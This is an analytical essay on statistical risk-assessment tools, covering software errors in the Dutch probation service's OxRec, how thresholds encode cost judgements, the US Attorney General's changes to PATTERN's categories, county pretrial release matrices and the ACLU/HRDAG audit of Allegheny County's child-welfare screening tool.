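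The press release also stated that the tool had misjudged the risk in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The inspectors had not counted recommendations, and neither scale has an error rate that high. A member of parliament asked about the figure, but the answer in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) only repeats the error rates of 21 and 6 per cent. The quarter may refer to combinations with a wrong category on at least one scale, a share that must lie between 21 and 27 per cent, depending on how often both categories were wrong.

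Running both calculations on the answers staff actually entered would give a better estimate, including how many people were put in the wrong category and the direction of each error. The Inspectorate's remark that the service could have retrained the model on its own data suggests that those answers still exist. Like the simulation, this rerun could not measure the effect of the changed definitions or the old Swedish data.

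### The suspension and what remains unknown

In July 2025, the Inspectorate told the boards of the three organisations about its first findings. The service corrected the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. When asked why the service had not stopped sooner, the state secretary for justice replied that many employees would have to work differently and that new arrangements took time to prepare. At the usual rate, staff would have run the tool about 25,000 times between the warning and the suspension, including some runs before the swap was corrected.

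*Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry's response to the report, describes the suspension as a pause. Staff continue to advise on the risk of reoffending using structured professional judgement, with checks such as a second reading by a colleague. The service intends to use OxRec again once it has verified all the software and made the other improvements. The ministry expected to report progress to parliament in autumn 2026.

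Nobody has established how the errors affected defendants. The inspectors did not study how far OxRec's results changed the service's advice, or how prosecutors and judges weighed that advice. They found 97 published court rulings that mention an OxRec estimate, all concerning general reoffending, the scale with the larger errors.

The state secretary regards the effect on past advice as impossible to reconstruct, because each recommendation depended on a human judgement that nobody can repeat. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) reports no known case of an unjustly heavier punishment, but this is weak reassurance when nobody has gone through the cases. According to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), the probation director Jessica Westerik could not rule out that the tool had led to people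 leaving prison too early or receiving longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely. She may be right about most cases, but staff's final judgements matched OxRec's category 78 per cent of the time, so it would be surprising if the wrong categories had never made a difference.

Rerunning the published formula on the stored answers could at least identify the people who were put in the wrong category. Their lawyers could then look at how much the advice and the ruling relied on that category. That would not require anyone to reconstruct what a probation officer was thinking in 2019.

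### Why the mistakes lasted seven years

Publication helped the inspectors identify the errors. They knew that 0.512 was wrong because the value in the scientific literature was 0.571, and they could see that the formulas were swapped because the 2019 article states which one belongs to which group. A regulator might have obtained the same information from the developers in confidence. Other people could not have, so a public formula is their only standard for checking a score.

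To check a score, a defence lawyer would have needed the client's thirteen answers, the coefficients from one paper and the formulas from another. One of the answers is a neighbourhood score, which Fazel and colleagues built from five statistics about each postcode area. Adding up the PSA's whole-number points is far easier.

Probation officers could see the answers, but their screens did not show the coefficients. They often never learn whether a person reoffends, so experience would not have taught them that the estimates were inaccurate. If a result looked odd, their training gave them a reason to doubt themselves. An internal podcast told them that their judgement was no more reliable than tossing a coin.

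Staff can see the points for each question in the service's three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, and the inspectors found no mistakes in how the software calculates them. This may only be because whole-number points are easier to program. However, the software omits the combined score that the manuals require when staff use more than one of the tools, so staff have to work it out themselves and may get it wrong.

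The scientific validation could not have caught the swap, because Fazel and colleagues tested the published formula in their own statistical software, not the software the service later ran. Even a later study of the service's actual scores could have missed the problem if it reported only AUC. Both formulas rise with the same total, so using the wrong one for everyone who was not detained leaves their ranking, and therefore their AUC, unchanged. A calibration check might well have exposed the error, since the predicted rates for this group were too high. The service did no regular validation after 2018. The inspectors also found that it had too few software tests to catch the mistakes, and that no single person or body was responsible for its risk tools.

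Earlier critics of OxRec looked closely at its factors. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, and members of parliament took up the question (Tweede Kamer, 2020). This criticism was serious, and it was possible because the list of factors was public, but it assumed that the software used those factors in the published way. Some of the later debate has not addressed that assumption either. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a tool built with a statistical method from the 1970s counts as an AI system under European law.

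### Checking software against reference cases

A tester could have found the swap in an afternoon with a few reference cases, which are invented people whose correct scores are known. The tester enters their answers into the live software and compares the results with those scores. For OxRec, two people with the same total, one who had not been detained and one who had served a year, would have revealed the swap. A third who misused drugs would have revealed the wrong coefficient.

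A test that used only people detained for less than six months, none of them drug users, would have revealed none of the three mistakes, because two cancel out for them and the third doesn't apply. The test cases should therefore include every possible answer at least once, and people on both sides of each boundary, such as six months in detention. The expected results should have several decimal places, since rounding to whole percentages can hide a small error like the one in the drug coefficient.

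Developers are well placed to publish such a set with the formula, because they know the correct results. Deployers would then run it before first use and after every change to the software, and publish the date and outcome. Outsiders would then know whether the software had passed, without needing to see its code or anyone's file. OxRec's developers offer a free online calculator, but it runs the original model, so its results would not have matched those of the Dutch formulas.

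Regular outside review is another way to find such errors. Version 1.2 of PATTERN, the tool US federal prisons use to estimate the risk of reoffending after release, also had scoring and coding discrepancies. Reviewers working for the Department of Justice found them in 2021, and the department moved to version 1.3. US law requires a review of PATTERN every year, but nothing required the Dutch service to check OxRec again after 2018.

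Reference cases test only whether the software turns recorded answers into the correct score. They would not have shown that Dutch staff were counting volunteers as employed, because the test begins with "employed" as the recorded answer.

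## Thresholds and the meaning of high risk

Somebody has to decide where "high" begins before even a correct score can be used to classify anyone as high risk. That decision is T, the step from score to category. It is a different kind of choice from the technical details of the formula, though it can look like one of them.

A risk tool adds up weights to get a person's score, then applies thresholds to give officials a label for it. The PSA gives a violent current offence a weight of 2 points and sets the threshold for its violence flag at 4. If the developer lowered that threshold to 2, the hypothetical 30-year-old would get a flag, although his total and his chance of arrest would stay the same.

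A judge can learn from a perfectly calibrated tool that 30 per cent of people with a certain score will be arrested, but still has to decide whether 30 per cent counts as high risk.

### What a threshold assumes about costs

A standard rule from decision theory links a threshold to the harm done by each kind of error. Suppose an official can either act against a person, for example by detaining them, or leave them alone. Let p be the chance that the person will have the event if left alone. Acting needlessly (a false positive) costs C_FP, and failing to act when the event follows (a false negative) costs C_FN. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

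acting: (1 − p) × C_FP

leaving alone: p × C_FN

Acting is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so the official minimises the expected cost by acting whenever p is above

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The best threshold depends only on how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive. Conversely, anyone who acts at a threshold t is treating a false negative as (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false positive, even if they have not thought about it.

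| Threshold | Calculation | How bad a false negative is, if a false positive counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.196 | 0.804 / 0.196 | 4.1 |

Two people can agree on every probability and still want different thresholds, because one of them minds needless detention more. Choosing the threshold that produces the fewest errors is also a value judgement, because it treats needless detention and mistaken release as equally bad. With calibrated probabilities, that threshold is 50 per cent. Weighing the two errors equally is unusual in criminal law. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer would, if applied to predictions, put the threshold at 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

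The rule assumes that acting always prevents the event. If acting prevents only half of the events, and a needless intervention does as much harm as a missed event, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67 because intervening does less good. The rule also requires a specific action to evaluate, which a high-risk label doesn't provide. When OxRec rates someone as high risk, a probation officer still has to write the advice and a judge still has to rule on it. The same label might support compulsory treatment in one case and a prison sentence in another. A needless prison sentence does far more harm than needless treatment, so no single threshold can be right for both. The ratios in the table therefore describe what a deployer has accepted only where crossing the threshold triggers a specific action.

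### The same word at three probabilities

The Dutch probation service uses the word "high" for three different levels of risk. Two come from OxRec's two scales. The third comes from the STATIC-99R, a list of ten questions on matters such as age and earlier convictions, which staff also use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* gives the boundaries.

| Tool and predicted event | Where "high" starts | Categories below it |
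|---|---|---|
| OxRec, any new offence | 50% | low to 30%, medium to 50% |
| OxRec, new violent offence | 30% | low to 10%, medium to 30% |
| STATIC-99R, new sexual offence | 19.6% | low to 7.8%, moderate-low to 9.7%, moderate-high to 19.6% |

A man with a 25 per cent chance of the event each scale predicts would be low risk on OxRec's general scale, medium on its violent scale and high on the STATIC-99R. These differences may be justified, because the cost rule implies a lower threshold for more serious offences. General reoffending includes minor offences, and most people would accept more false alarms to prevent a rape than to prevent a theft.

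A label such as "high" is hard to interpret without a percentage. OxRec's advisory report gives a percentage next to the label, so a judge can notice that "high" means 52 per cent in one case and 85 per cent in another. A training podcast suggested that when probation staff judged the risk to be medium and OxRec rated it low, they might check whether the percentage was only a point or two below the boundary. They cannot do this with the STATIC-99R, because the software shows them a label but no probability. The inspectors saw a danger that staff would misread the categories. The danger extends to judges, since published court rulings refer to the STATIC-99R 65 times.

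Even the 19.6 per cent is uncertain in the Netherlands, because it comes from the developers' documentation and they built the STATIC-99R mostly on North American data. A Dutch study found that the tool ranked men reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.74, but as *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* points out, nobody tested its calibration there. Dutch men with 6 points, where "high" starts, may therefore reoffend more or less often than the label implies. A man with only 4 points can also be rated "high", because the service's manual moves him up one category if he has a high result on a companion tool, the STABLE-2007.

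### How the US Attorney General moved PATTERN's thresholds

The First Step Act of 2018 lets many US federal prisoners earn time credits by taking part in approved programmes. Score thresholds on PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) determine a prisoner's risk category, which affects how many credits they earn and whether they can use them. PATTERN has a general scale and a violent scale, with separate versions for men and women. The general scale predicts a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years of release, leaving out most traffic offences.

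After reviewers found the coding errors in version 1.2, consultants re-estimated the weights to produce version 1.3. They set the thresholds so that each category would hold about the same share of people as before. Their report, the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), came out that December. Four months later, the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) announced that the department would adopt version 1.3 but, at the Attorney General's direction, with new thresholds on the general scale.

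| Category | Men, December 2021 | Men, April 2022 | Women, December 2021 | Women, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | up to 11 | up to 5 | up to 10 | up to 7 |
| Low | 12–32 | 6–39 | 11–34 | 8–38 |
| Medium | 33–44 | 40–54 | 35–51 | 39–52 |
| High | 45 or more | 55 or more | 52 or more | 53 or more |

The December and April proposals used the same weights but different score ranges. A man with 35 points was medium risk under the December proposal and low risk under the April one, with no change in his record.

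The department said it made the change to let more people earn credits, to reduce racial and ethnic disparities in the earlier groupings, and to keep protecting public safety. To protect public safety, it left the violent scale's thresholds unchanged. On that scale, 9.2 per cent of men in the low category were later arrested for violence, whereas 32.7 per cent of men in the new low category on the general scale reoffended in some way. A 32.7 per cent risk of general reoffending would count as medium risk on OxRec, though its longest forecast is two years and it defines reoffending differently.

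To estimate the effect, the department applied both sets of ranges to people released in fiscal years 2016 and 2017. The figures below are the percentages in the minimum and low categories on the general scale.

| Group | Men, old ranges | Men, new ranges | Women, old ranges | Women, new ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44.0 | 55.2 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| White | 55.7 | 65.2 | 79.0 | 83.7 |
| Black | 31.7 | 43.1 | 73.9 | 79.4 |
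| Hispanic | 51.0 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 86.6 |
| Native American | 21.7 | 33.8 | 64.8 | 73.0 |
| Asian | 70.0 | 78.9 | 91.1 | 93.0 |

The change would have moved about 7,800 of the roughly 69,900 men in these data from medium to low risk. This estimate covers people who had already left prison, and the department did not publish how many prisoners changed category in 2022.

Whether the change reduced racial disparity depends on the measure. The department stressed that the share of Black men in the lower categories would grow by 36 per cent, against 17 per cent for white men. But the gap between the two groups would narrow only from 24 percentage points to 22. White men had been 1.76 times as likely as Black men to be in the lower categories. The report puts the new ratio at 1.42, which looks like a mistake, since its own percentages give 1.51. For Native American men, it lists 1.70, but the percentages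 give 1.93.

The comparison reverses for the men left out. Black men were 1.54 times as likely as white men to be rated medium or high risk under the old ranges, and they are 1.64 times as likely under the new ones. More Black men benefit than would have under the old ranges, which is a real gain for them, but it is harder to call the change a clear reduction in disparity.

### One point on either side of the line

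A hypothetical 35-year-old prisoner gets 21 points on the general scale for his age, 16 for his criminal history and 3 for a minor act of violence between five and ten years ago. He has no high-school diploma, has not had the drug treatment he needs and has completed no programmes, but he has no disciplinary record. His total is 40, so he is medium risk.

A prisoner who scores one point above the low-risk range loses that point and becomes low risk if he enrols in a class for the GED, a high-school equivalency certificate. Being on the waiting list may be enough. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) notes that the Bureau of Prisons counts people on the list as participants, although the tool's developers did not.

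| | Score of 39 (low) | Score of 40 (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for every 30 days of programmes | 15 days | 10 days |
| Credit after 360 days of programmes | 180 days | 120 days |
| Can normally use credit to leave prison early | Yes | No |

The last row matters most. Because of a single point, he earns 60 fewer days of credit at 40 and can't normally apply the other 120 to an earlier transfer out of prison, which is the usual way to use them.

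Even at 39, he gets the higher rate only if his risk has not increased over two consecutive assessments. To move to prerelease custody, he must have been minimum or low risk at his last two reassessments, unless a warden makes an exception. A man who has just dropped from 40 therefore has to keep his new category at the next reassessment. For early transfer to supervised release, only the last reassessment counts. People convicted of some crimes cannot use credits at all.

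The higher of the two categories counts, so his result on the violent scale can also override the general one. He scores 24 on the violent scale before enrolling and 23 afterwards, and the low category for men ends at 24. Two more points after he enrols would make him medium risk even if his general score were low. Among men released in the fiscal year 2019, 4.5 per cent were low enough on the general scale but not on the violent one.

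Every threshold produces cases like this, and moving the line to 42 would only change which people are affected. A deployer can control how much depends on a single point. It could, for example, gradually raise the rate at which people earn credits as their scores fall, though the First Step Act ties credits to categories.

### One threshold, different risks

The cost rule compares a threshold with a person's probability of reoffending, but PATTERN sets its threshold in points. A threshold in points can stand in for one in probability only if a given score means the same risk for everyone, and it does not. In its 2021 review, the National Institute of Justice plotted reoffending against general scores for women released in the fiscal years 2014 and 2015. At 35 points, then the start of the medium category, about 54 per cent of white women reoffended, compared with 44 per cent of Black and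 Hispanic women. Black and Hispanic women were therefore losing the benefits of a low rating at a lower risk than white women.

Moving the threshold to 39 could not fix this, and the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged that its new thresholds would not directly correct the differences in prediction. Separate thresholds for each racial group could correct them, but they would make a prisoner's race part of the decision, which raises constitutional problems.

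The balance of errors also differs between men and women. In the 2019 releases, 29 per cent of men who did not reoffend scored above the threshold on the general scale, and 30 per cent of men who did reoffend scored below it. For women the figures were 11 and 64 per cent. Reoffending rates within each category are roughly the same for both sexes, at about a third in the low category. But far fewer women score above the threshold, so most women who reoffend come from below it. A reader would not guess this difference from the thresholds alone, which were 40 for men and 39 for women.

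### What publishing a threshold leaves out

PATTERN shows that governments sometimes publish their thresholds. The US Department of Justice released the ranges, its aims in setting them, the expected reoffending rates and the effect on each racial group. This is more than many deployers disclose, and it lets an outsider recalculate the ratios and see that some are wrong. The published ranges are also still informative about later practice, because the National Institute of Justice used the same ones in its August 2024 review.

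In its announcement, the department does not explain why the low category for men ends at 39 instead of 36 or 42. Its three aims conflict, because a higher line gives more people credits but also releases more people who will reoffend. Someone had to decide how to balance these effects, and the department did not publish that reasoning. It also did not explain why it narrowed the minimum category. A man with 8 points would have been minimum risk under the December ranges but is low risk under the April ones. This change neither affects his credits nor serves the stated aim of widening opportunity.

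The reasons for the earlier thresholds were unclear even to the department's own consultants, who had access to the data and the developers. Official reports had described the thresholds mainly as multiples of the average reoffending rate, with "high" starting at 1.66 times the average in the first version and 1.5 times in version 1.2. The consultants noticed that the multiples had changed while the share of people in each category had stayed about the same. They inferred that the department had apparently started with the shares it wanted and then found multiples to match.

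A published threshold can also be wrong. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), the Department of Justice had printed 11 as the start of the low-risk category for men, but its analysis had used 9.

The American Civil Liberties Union, in a submission to the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice’s Continued Review* (2022), called the setting of these thresholds a policy choice. The Attorney General's decision that April supports this view, because he moved the cutoff without any change in the evidence about who reoffends. An elected government may be the right body to make such a choice, and in this case the public at least knows which official made it. In the Dutch case, the inspectors sorted OxRec's percentages into categories according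 to the developer's instructions, which suggests that researchers in Oxford decided what "high" would mean to Dutch judges.

The most useful missing information would be the rejected alternatives. A table could show, for several possible cutoffs, how many people in each group would gain credits and how many of them would probably reoffend. Readers could then see what the Attorney General gave up by choosing 39, and debate that choice. The department had already done something similar in its 2019 and 2020 reports, which set out several possible sets of thresholds for the earlier versions.

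## Local rules that turn the same score into different recommendations

Congress set the consequences of PATTERN's categories by tying time credits to them, but no single body has done the same for the PSA. Each jurisdiction writes its own release conditions matrix, the function L in the notation above, so two people with identical scores can leave jail under different conditions.

### How a county builds its matrix

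A matrix consists of a grid that gives a release level for each pair of scores and a table that lists the conditions for each level. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) recommends that a local policy team, or a subcommittee of it, draw up both. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* says the members usually include judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, jail and pretrial staff, court administrators and people who work with victims. Its list does not include former defendants or members of the public.

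The team chooses the level for each box in the grid, the conditions for each level, and whether to add guidance about particular charges. State law limits these choices. Because the law determines who is eligible for detention, APPR leaves detention out of its model grids and expects judges to consult the matrix only after they have decided to release someone. Money and staff also limit what the team can choose. A county with no pretrial officers cannot realistically require monthly visits to one, so APPR suggests making an inventory of local pretrial services for the meeting. Two teams that agree completely about risk may therefore write different tables.

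A new team does not know how often local people with each score miss court or get arrested. APPR suggests that the team start with success rates from the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA, then revise the matrix once it has local data. Tuolumne County (2024), in California, acknowledges on its matrix that it borrowed its percentages this way. The percentages on a county's matrix may therefore describe people from other places.

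Research on release conditions leaves many choices to the team. In APPR's summary, court reminders improve appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 per cent. Two studies found that monitoring improved court appearance most among people at moderate or higher risk, and made no difference or did harm among people at lower risk. No study has found a practically useful reduction in arrests. These findings support reminders for everyone and little supervision for people with low scores, but they don't settle what to do with a man who scores 3 and 4 on scales that run to 6.

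### One defendant in two places

The hypothetical 30-year-old has those scores and no violence flag. The grid in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* places him at Level 3 of 5. The grid in the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from California's Calaveras County Probation Department, places him at Level 1 of 3.

The New Orleans row for a failure-to-appear score of 3 has five levels for six columns. The gap belongs under a new-arrest score of 1. That combination is impossible because, under the PSA's point system, anyone with two failure-to-appear points also has at least one new-arrest point.

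The level numbers are not comparable, but the conditions are.

| | New Orleans, Level 3 | Calaveras, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Court dates | Text reminder 48 hours before | Notification |
| Checks for new arrests | Monthly | None listed |
| Meetings in person | One a month | None |
| Phone calls | One a month | None |
| Other conditions | None listed | Those that state law requires of everyone |

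His supervision in New Orleans is close to the strictest level in Calaveras, which requires phone check-ins and a monthly office visit and may include other conditions. New Orleans has two levels above his, and the top one calls for a detention hearing, which APPR's model grids leave out.

The grids also change how much a mistake in his record matters. Without the pending charge he would score 2 and 2. In New Orleans that would move him from Level 3 to Level 1, which involves no supervision, so his lawyer there has a strong reason to find out whether the earlier case is still open. In Calaveras he is at Level 1 either way, so correcting the record would not change his presumptive conditions.

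For his scores, Calaveras lists an 81 per cent chance of appearing in court and a 68 per cent chance of avoiding arrest. These are probably averages from the PSA's development sites, since APPR's templates include such figures. If so, the officials who drew up the grid were willing to release people without supervision at an estimated 32 per cent risk of arrest. Officials in New Orleans were not willing to release people without supervision if they had the same scores.

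Neither document has a date, and Calaveras labels its own a sample. Slides from the Center for Effective Public Policy (2025), which runs APPR, include one on the Calaveras matrix, and Calaveras County Probation Department's *SB 36 Pretrial Release* confirms that the county uses the PSA. The matrix is therefore probably fairly recent, but judges there may not use this version. Nothing in the New Orleans document indicates its year. This comparison is between two sets of written rules, which may differ from the rules either place uses now.

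### Rules that bypass the scores

If police had booked the man for a violent offence, he would have had a violence flag. New Orleans raises the level by one when there is a flag, so he would have moved to Level 4, with two meetings and two phone calls a month. A person already at Level 4 would move to Level 5 and have a detention hearing. The Calaveras sample contains no rule about the flag. The San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *Public Safety Assessment (PSA) Decision-Matrix Framework (DMF)* (2021) commits the department only to considering the flag when it sets monitoring conditions, so even a reader with the complete framework cannot predict the result.

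Many teams also write rules about the current charge. APPR gives the example of a person with no criminal history who is charged with first-degree violence. That person would score very low and, without such a rule, might get no conditions. APPR also notes that the PSA does not specifically predict sexual offences, drink-driving or domestic violence. These are real gaps in the tool, and a judge may reasonably want a no-contact order whatever the scores. But APPR advises teams to keep such exceptions few, so that they do not overshadow the rule. San Francisco does not seem to have done so during its pilot, since exclusions and bump-ups were common in the cases that Lum and colleagues examined.

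A court can also use the charge to decide whose risk to assess. The Los Angeles Superior Court (2023) has a procedure for setting risk-based release conditions before arraignment, the first court hearing. It covers only people arrested for certain misdemeanors and non-violent, low-level felonies, so the quality of the assessment makes no difference to anyone else at that stage.

### When the charge counts for more than the risk

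Lowder, Kamara and Kent (2023), in *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, collected the matrices of 29 Indiana counties to find out how often charges dominate. The response rate was 88.6 per cent, and every county had state certification for its pretrial programme or was seeking it. All 29 counties used the same risk tool, part of the Indiana Risk Assessment System, which the state's judges adopted in 2010 (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2023).

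The researchers coded each matrix with a structured protocol. The matrices shared features but differed in layout and in the kinds of release and supervision they offered. Overall, they gave the current charge more weight than the risk score. Lowder and colleagues estimate that the tool probably explains 20 to 36 per cent of the variability in decisions.

That estimate assumes that judges follow the matrices at typical rates, so it doesn't measure what happened to defendants in the 29 counties. It also can't be applied to the PSA, since the Calaveras grid, for example, doesn't include the charge. The finding about the matrices themselves is firmer, because the researchers could get it directly from the documents. A resident of one of these counties who studied only the risk tool would miss the half of the matrix that has more influence on the recommendation.

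Giving weight to the charge can be reasonable, because the cost rule for thresholds allows more caution where the possible harm is greater, and a court may care about more than prediction. But the current charge concerns what a person allegedly did, while the court is trying to prevent future harm. APPR itself criticises bail schedules, which set an amount of money for each charge, saying that no reliable research links more serious charges to missed hearings or new arrests. A matrix that puts the charge first follows much the same logic, with supervision in place of money. Lowder and colleagues warn that such a matrix may limit how well a tool can help to manage risk.

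### Who makes the local rules

Solow-Niederman, Choi and Van den Broeck (2019), in *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment*, argue that people who debate whether a tool is fair or biased overlook the institutions that design and use it. Using California's Money Bail Reform Act of 2017 as their example, they describe a tension between setting a single top-down standard of fairness and accuracy and adapting the tool to local conditions. They want legislators to think harder about which level of government decides what.

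The same problem arises when a legislature requires a risk tool but leaves the matrix to each county, because the county then decides how much liberty a person loses at a given score. Legislators debate bills in public, but a policy team may settle its matrix in a meeting, and few people outside the courthouse are likely to notice. The team may start from a draft that a few members prepared beforehand, a practice APPR mentions as useful.

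There is still a good case for local control. Team members know how many officers the county has and what its jail is like, and some may answer to local voters. A statewide grid would depend on services that some counties lack.

Local rules can produce a statewide pattern that no county would see in its own figures. Solow-Niederman and colleagues name Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison comes out one way within every group and the opposite way when the groups are combined, as one possible consequence of the California law. It could arise, for example, when County A has a strict matrix and County B a lenient one.

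| | Black defendants under supervision | White defendants under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| County A | 56 of 80 (70%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| County B | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Both counties | 58 of 100 (58%) | 27 of 100 (27%) |

Each county supervises white defendants slightly more often than Black defendants. In the two counties combined, however, Black defendants are more than twice as likely to be under supervision, because most of them are in the strict county. Someone would have to compare the counties' matrices to find the cause.

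### From probabilities to a household label in Allegheny County

The most detailed evidence of how local rules affect the use of a score comes from child welfare. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, staff consider the tool's score in deciding whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation whenever the allegation includes abuse or severe neglect, so the tool plays no part in those decisions.

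*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the tool's second version, which replaced the first in late 2018. This version predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years of the call. The developers trained and tested it on 45,801 records of children whose cases the county had investigated between 2010 and 2014. They used LASSO, a statistical method that drops variables that add little to the prediction. It kept 126 variables and gave each a weight. The AUC was 0.76 overall, 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others.

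Hotline staff never see the probability that the model produces for each child. The software converts it to a score from 1 to 20 by comparing it with the test data, in which each score covers 5 per cent of the records. A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5 per cent. In the test data, about 55 per cent of children with a 20 were removed within two years, so the score does not mean that removal is almost certain.

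The software then combines the children named in the call. If their scores are s₁ to sₙ, the household's score is

S = max(s₁, …, sₙ)

Taking the maximum of the children's scores pushes a call's score up. Only 15 per cent of the individual records score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of three children scored that high would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 per cent. Siblings share parents and records, so the real effect is smaller but still large. In the test data, about 24 per cent of calls met the high-risk rule, which requires a score of at least 18 and a child of the right age.

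The county's rules, which it calls protocols, determine what happens next. The county changed them several times while it was using the second version. The table compares the April 2019 rules with the later ones in *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG).

| Protocol | April 2019 | Later rule | What follows |
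|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Household score of 18 or more and a child aged 16 or younger | Household score of 18 or more and a child under 16 | Investigation, unless a supervisor overrides it |
| Low risk | Household score of 10 or less and all children at least 12 | Household score of 12 or less and all children at least 7 | Recommendation not to investigate |
| Neither | All other calls | All other calls | Staff decide |

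In April 2019 the county made no recommendation about a household with a score of 12 and children aged 8 and 10. Under the later rule it recommended against investigating such a household, a change that didn't require altering any of the weights. The difference in the high-risk rule may not be a real change. The 2019 report defines the group as 16 or younger, but the on-screen message it specifies refers to children under 16, so the treatment of a 16-year-old is unclear from the report alone.

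### What the auditors found

The auditors use a hypothetical family to show the effect of combining scores. Its three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, have scores of 5, 10 and 18, and the call is about the five-year-old. The software could show staff all three scores, or only the five-year-old's score of 5. Under the county's rule, the 15-year-old's score of 18 places the whole family in the high-risk protocol.

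The auditors applied several such policies to the county's data. When each child was scored separately, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score except 1 and 20. Under the household protocol, 33 per cent of Black households were classed as high risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. Like the county, the auditors counted a household as Black if the records listed at least one person on the call as Black. Family size did not explain the gap, because Black households had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children.

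The choice of policy also affected how accurate the tool appeared. The auditors tested six combinations of scoring and outcome, with each measured for either the child or the household. The tool often did best when they measured it child by child, as its developers generally had. When they measured it in a way closer to how the county used it, it sometimes had a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial gaps. The developers did some analysis at the household level. A table in the 2019 report gives the share of high-risk calls that ended in a removal as 47.6 per cent, though the text beside it gives about 43 per cent.

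The audit also examined the formula itself, which uses several permanent markers, such as whether a parent has ever been in juvenile probation. Retraining the model without these "ever-in" variables reduced the AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737. The markers interact with the household rule, since each extra person is another chance of finding a record. Among calls involving five or more people, the high-risk rule covered 47.4 per cent of Black households and 30 per cent of others. Removing the markers narrowed this gap modestly, from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

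The auditors also found pairs of children whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a history of behavioural health care. The child with that entry scored up to three points higher, enough to move a child from 15 to 18 and the household into the high-risk protocol. The US Justice Department was examining the tool over possible discrimination against families with disabilities, according to an Associated Press report carried by WESA in January 2023 (*Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny*, 2023). HRDAG (2023) describes the same concern, that the tool was "forever flagging" disabled parents.

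The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by the time they published. One possible defence of the household score is that county policy already required staff to assess every child on a call before the county had the tool. If a caseworker is going to look at all three children anyway, it makes some sense to let the child at greatest risk determine whether the visit happens.

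The developers also responded to the worry that the tool predicts only the agency's own behaviour. They linked the scores to hospital records and found that the odds of a later injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk call as after other calls, so the label has some connection with harm that doctors observe. The connection was weaker for Black children (1.41 times the odds) than for others (1.89 times). This is a concern because the label is applied to Black households more often, and the overall result alone would not have revealed the difference.

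### What the county published and what it gave on request

Before the audit, Allegheny County had published the names of the variables, the April 2019 protocols, an ethical review, two outside evaluations and reports on the methods of both versions, but not the weights. According to the 2019 report, the weights were "available upon request". The Allegheny County Department of Human Services repeated the offer in 2020 in its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model*, which concerned a different tool.

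The county gave the auditors weights for several versions of the tool, anonymised records from 2010 to 2014 and three months of data from the live system. Few of the findings would have been possible without this cooperation. A parent would find it harder to check a score, and many affected families may not know the tool exists, according to reporting the auditors cite.

Allegheny County published its local rules but gave out the weights only on request, whereas the PSA's weights are public and its local matrix can be hard to find. The county's published account could also be out of date, since the weights in use in July 2021 differed slightly from those of the version in the 2019 report. The auditors had to invent a name, V2.1, to tell the two versions apart. Someone who had obtained the earlier weights could have calculated the wrong score for a call that July.

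The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, currently describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years, but the model in the 2019 report and the audit predicts removal from home. These outcomes differ because a child can suffer harm without being removed, and an agency can remove a child who would have been safe.

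### Public matrices and their missing history

Local rules are often public. Utah Courts post frameworks for the PSA by county, and New Orleans and Calaveras put theirs online. The Judicial Council of California (2024) includes each county's release conditions framework in a statewide report, along with the name of the risk tool and whether staff conduct interviews, so researchers can compare counties without having to find fifty or so separate documents.

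A posted matrix answers only some of a defendant's questions. A man whose hearing took place in March 2023 needs the matrix that applied then, and he loses that evidence if the county replaces the old file with a new one. He also needs the list of charges that raise a level or exclude people, which may be in a separate policy. A yearly report helps with the first problem, but it cannot show which rules applied on a given day if the county changed them during the year.

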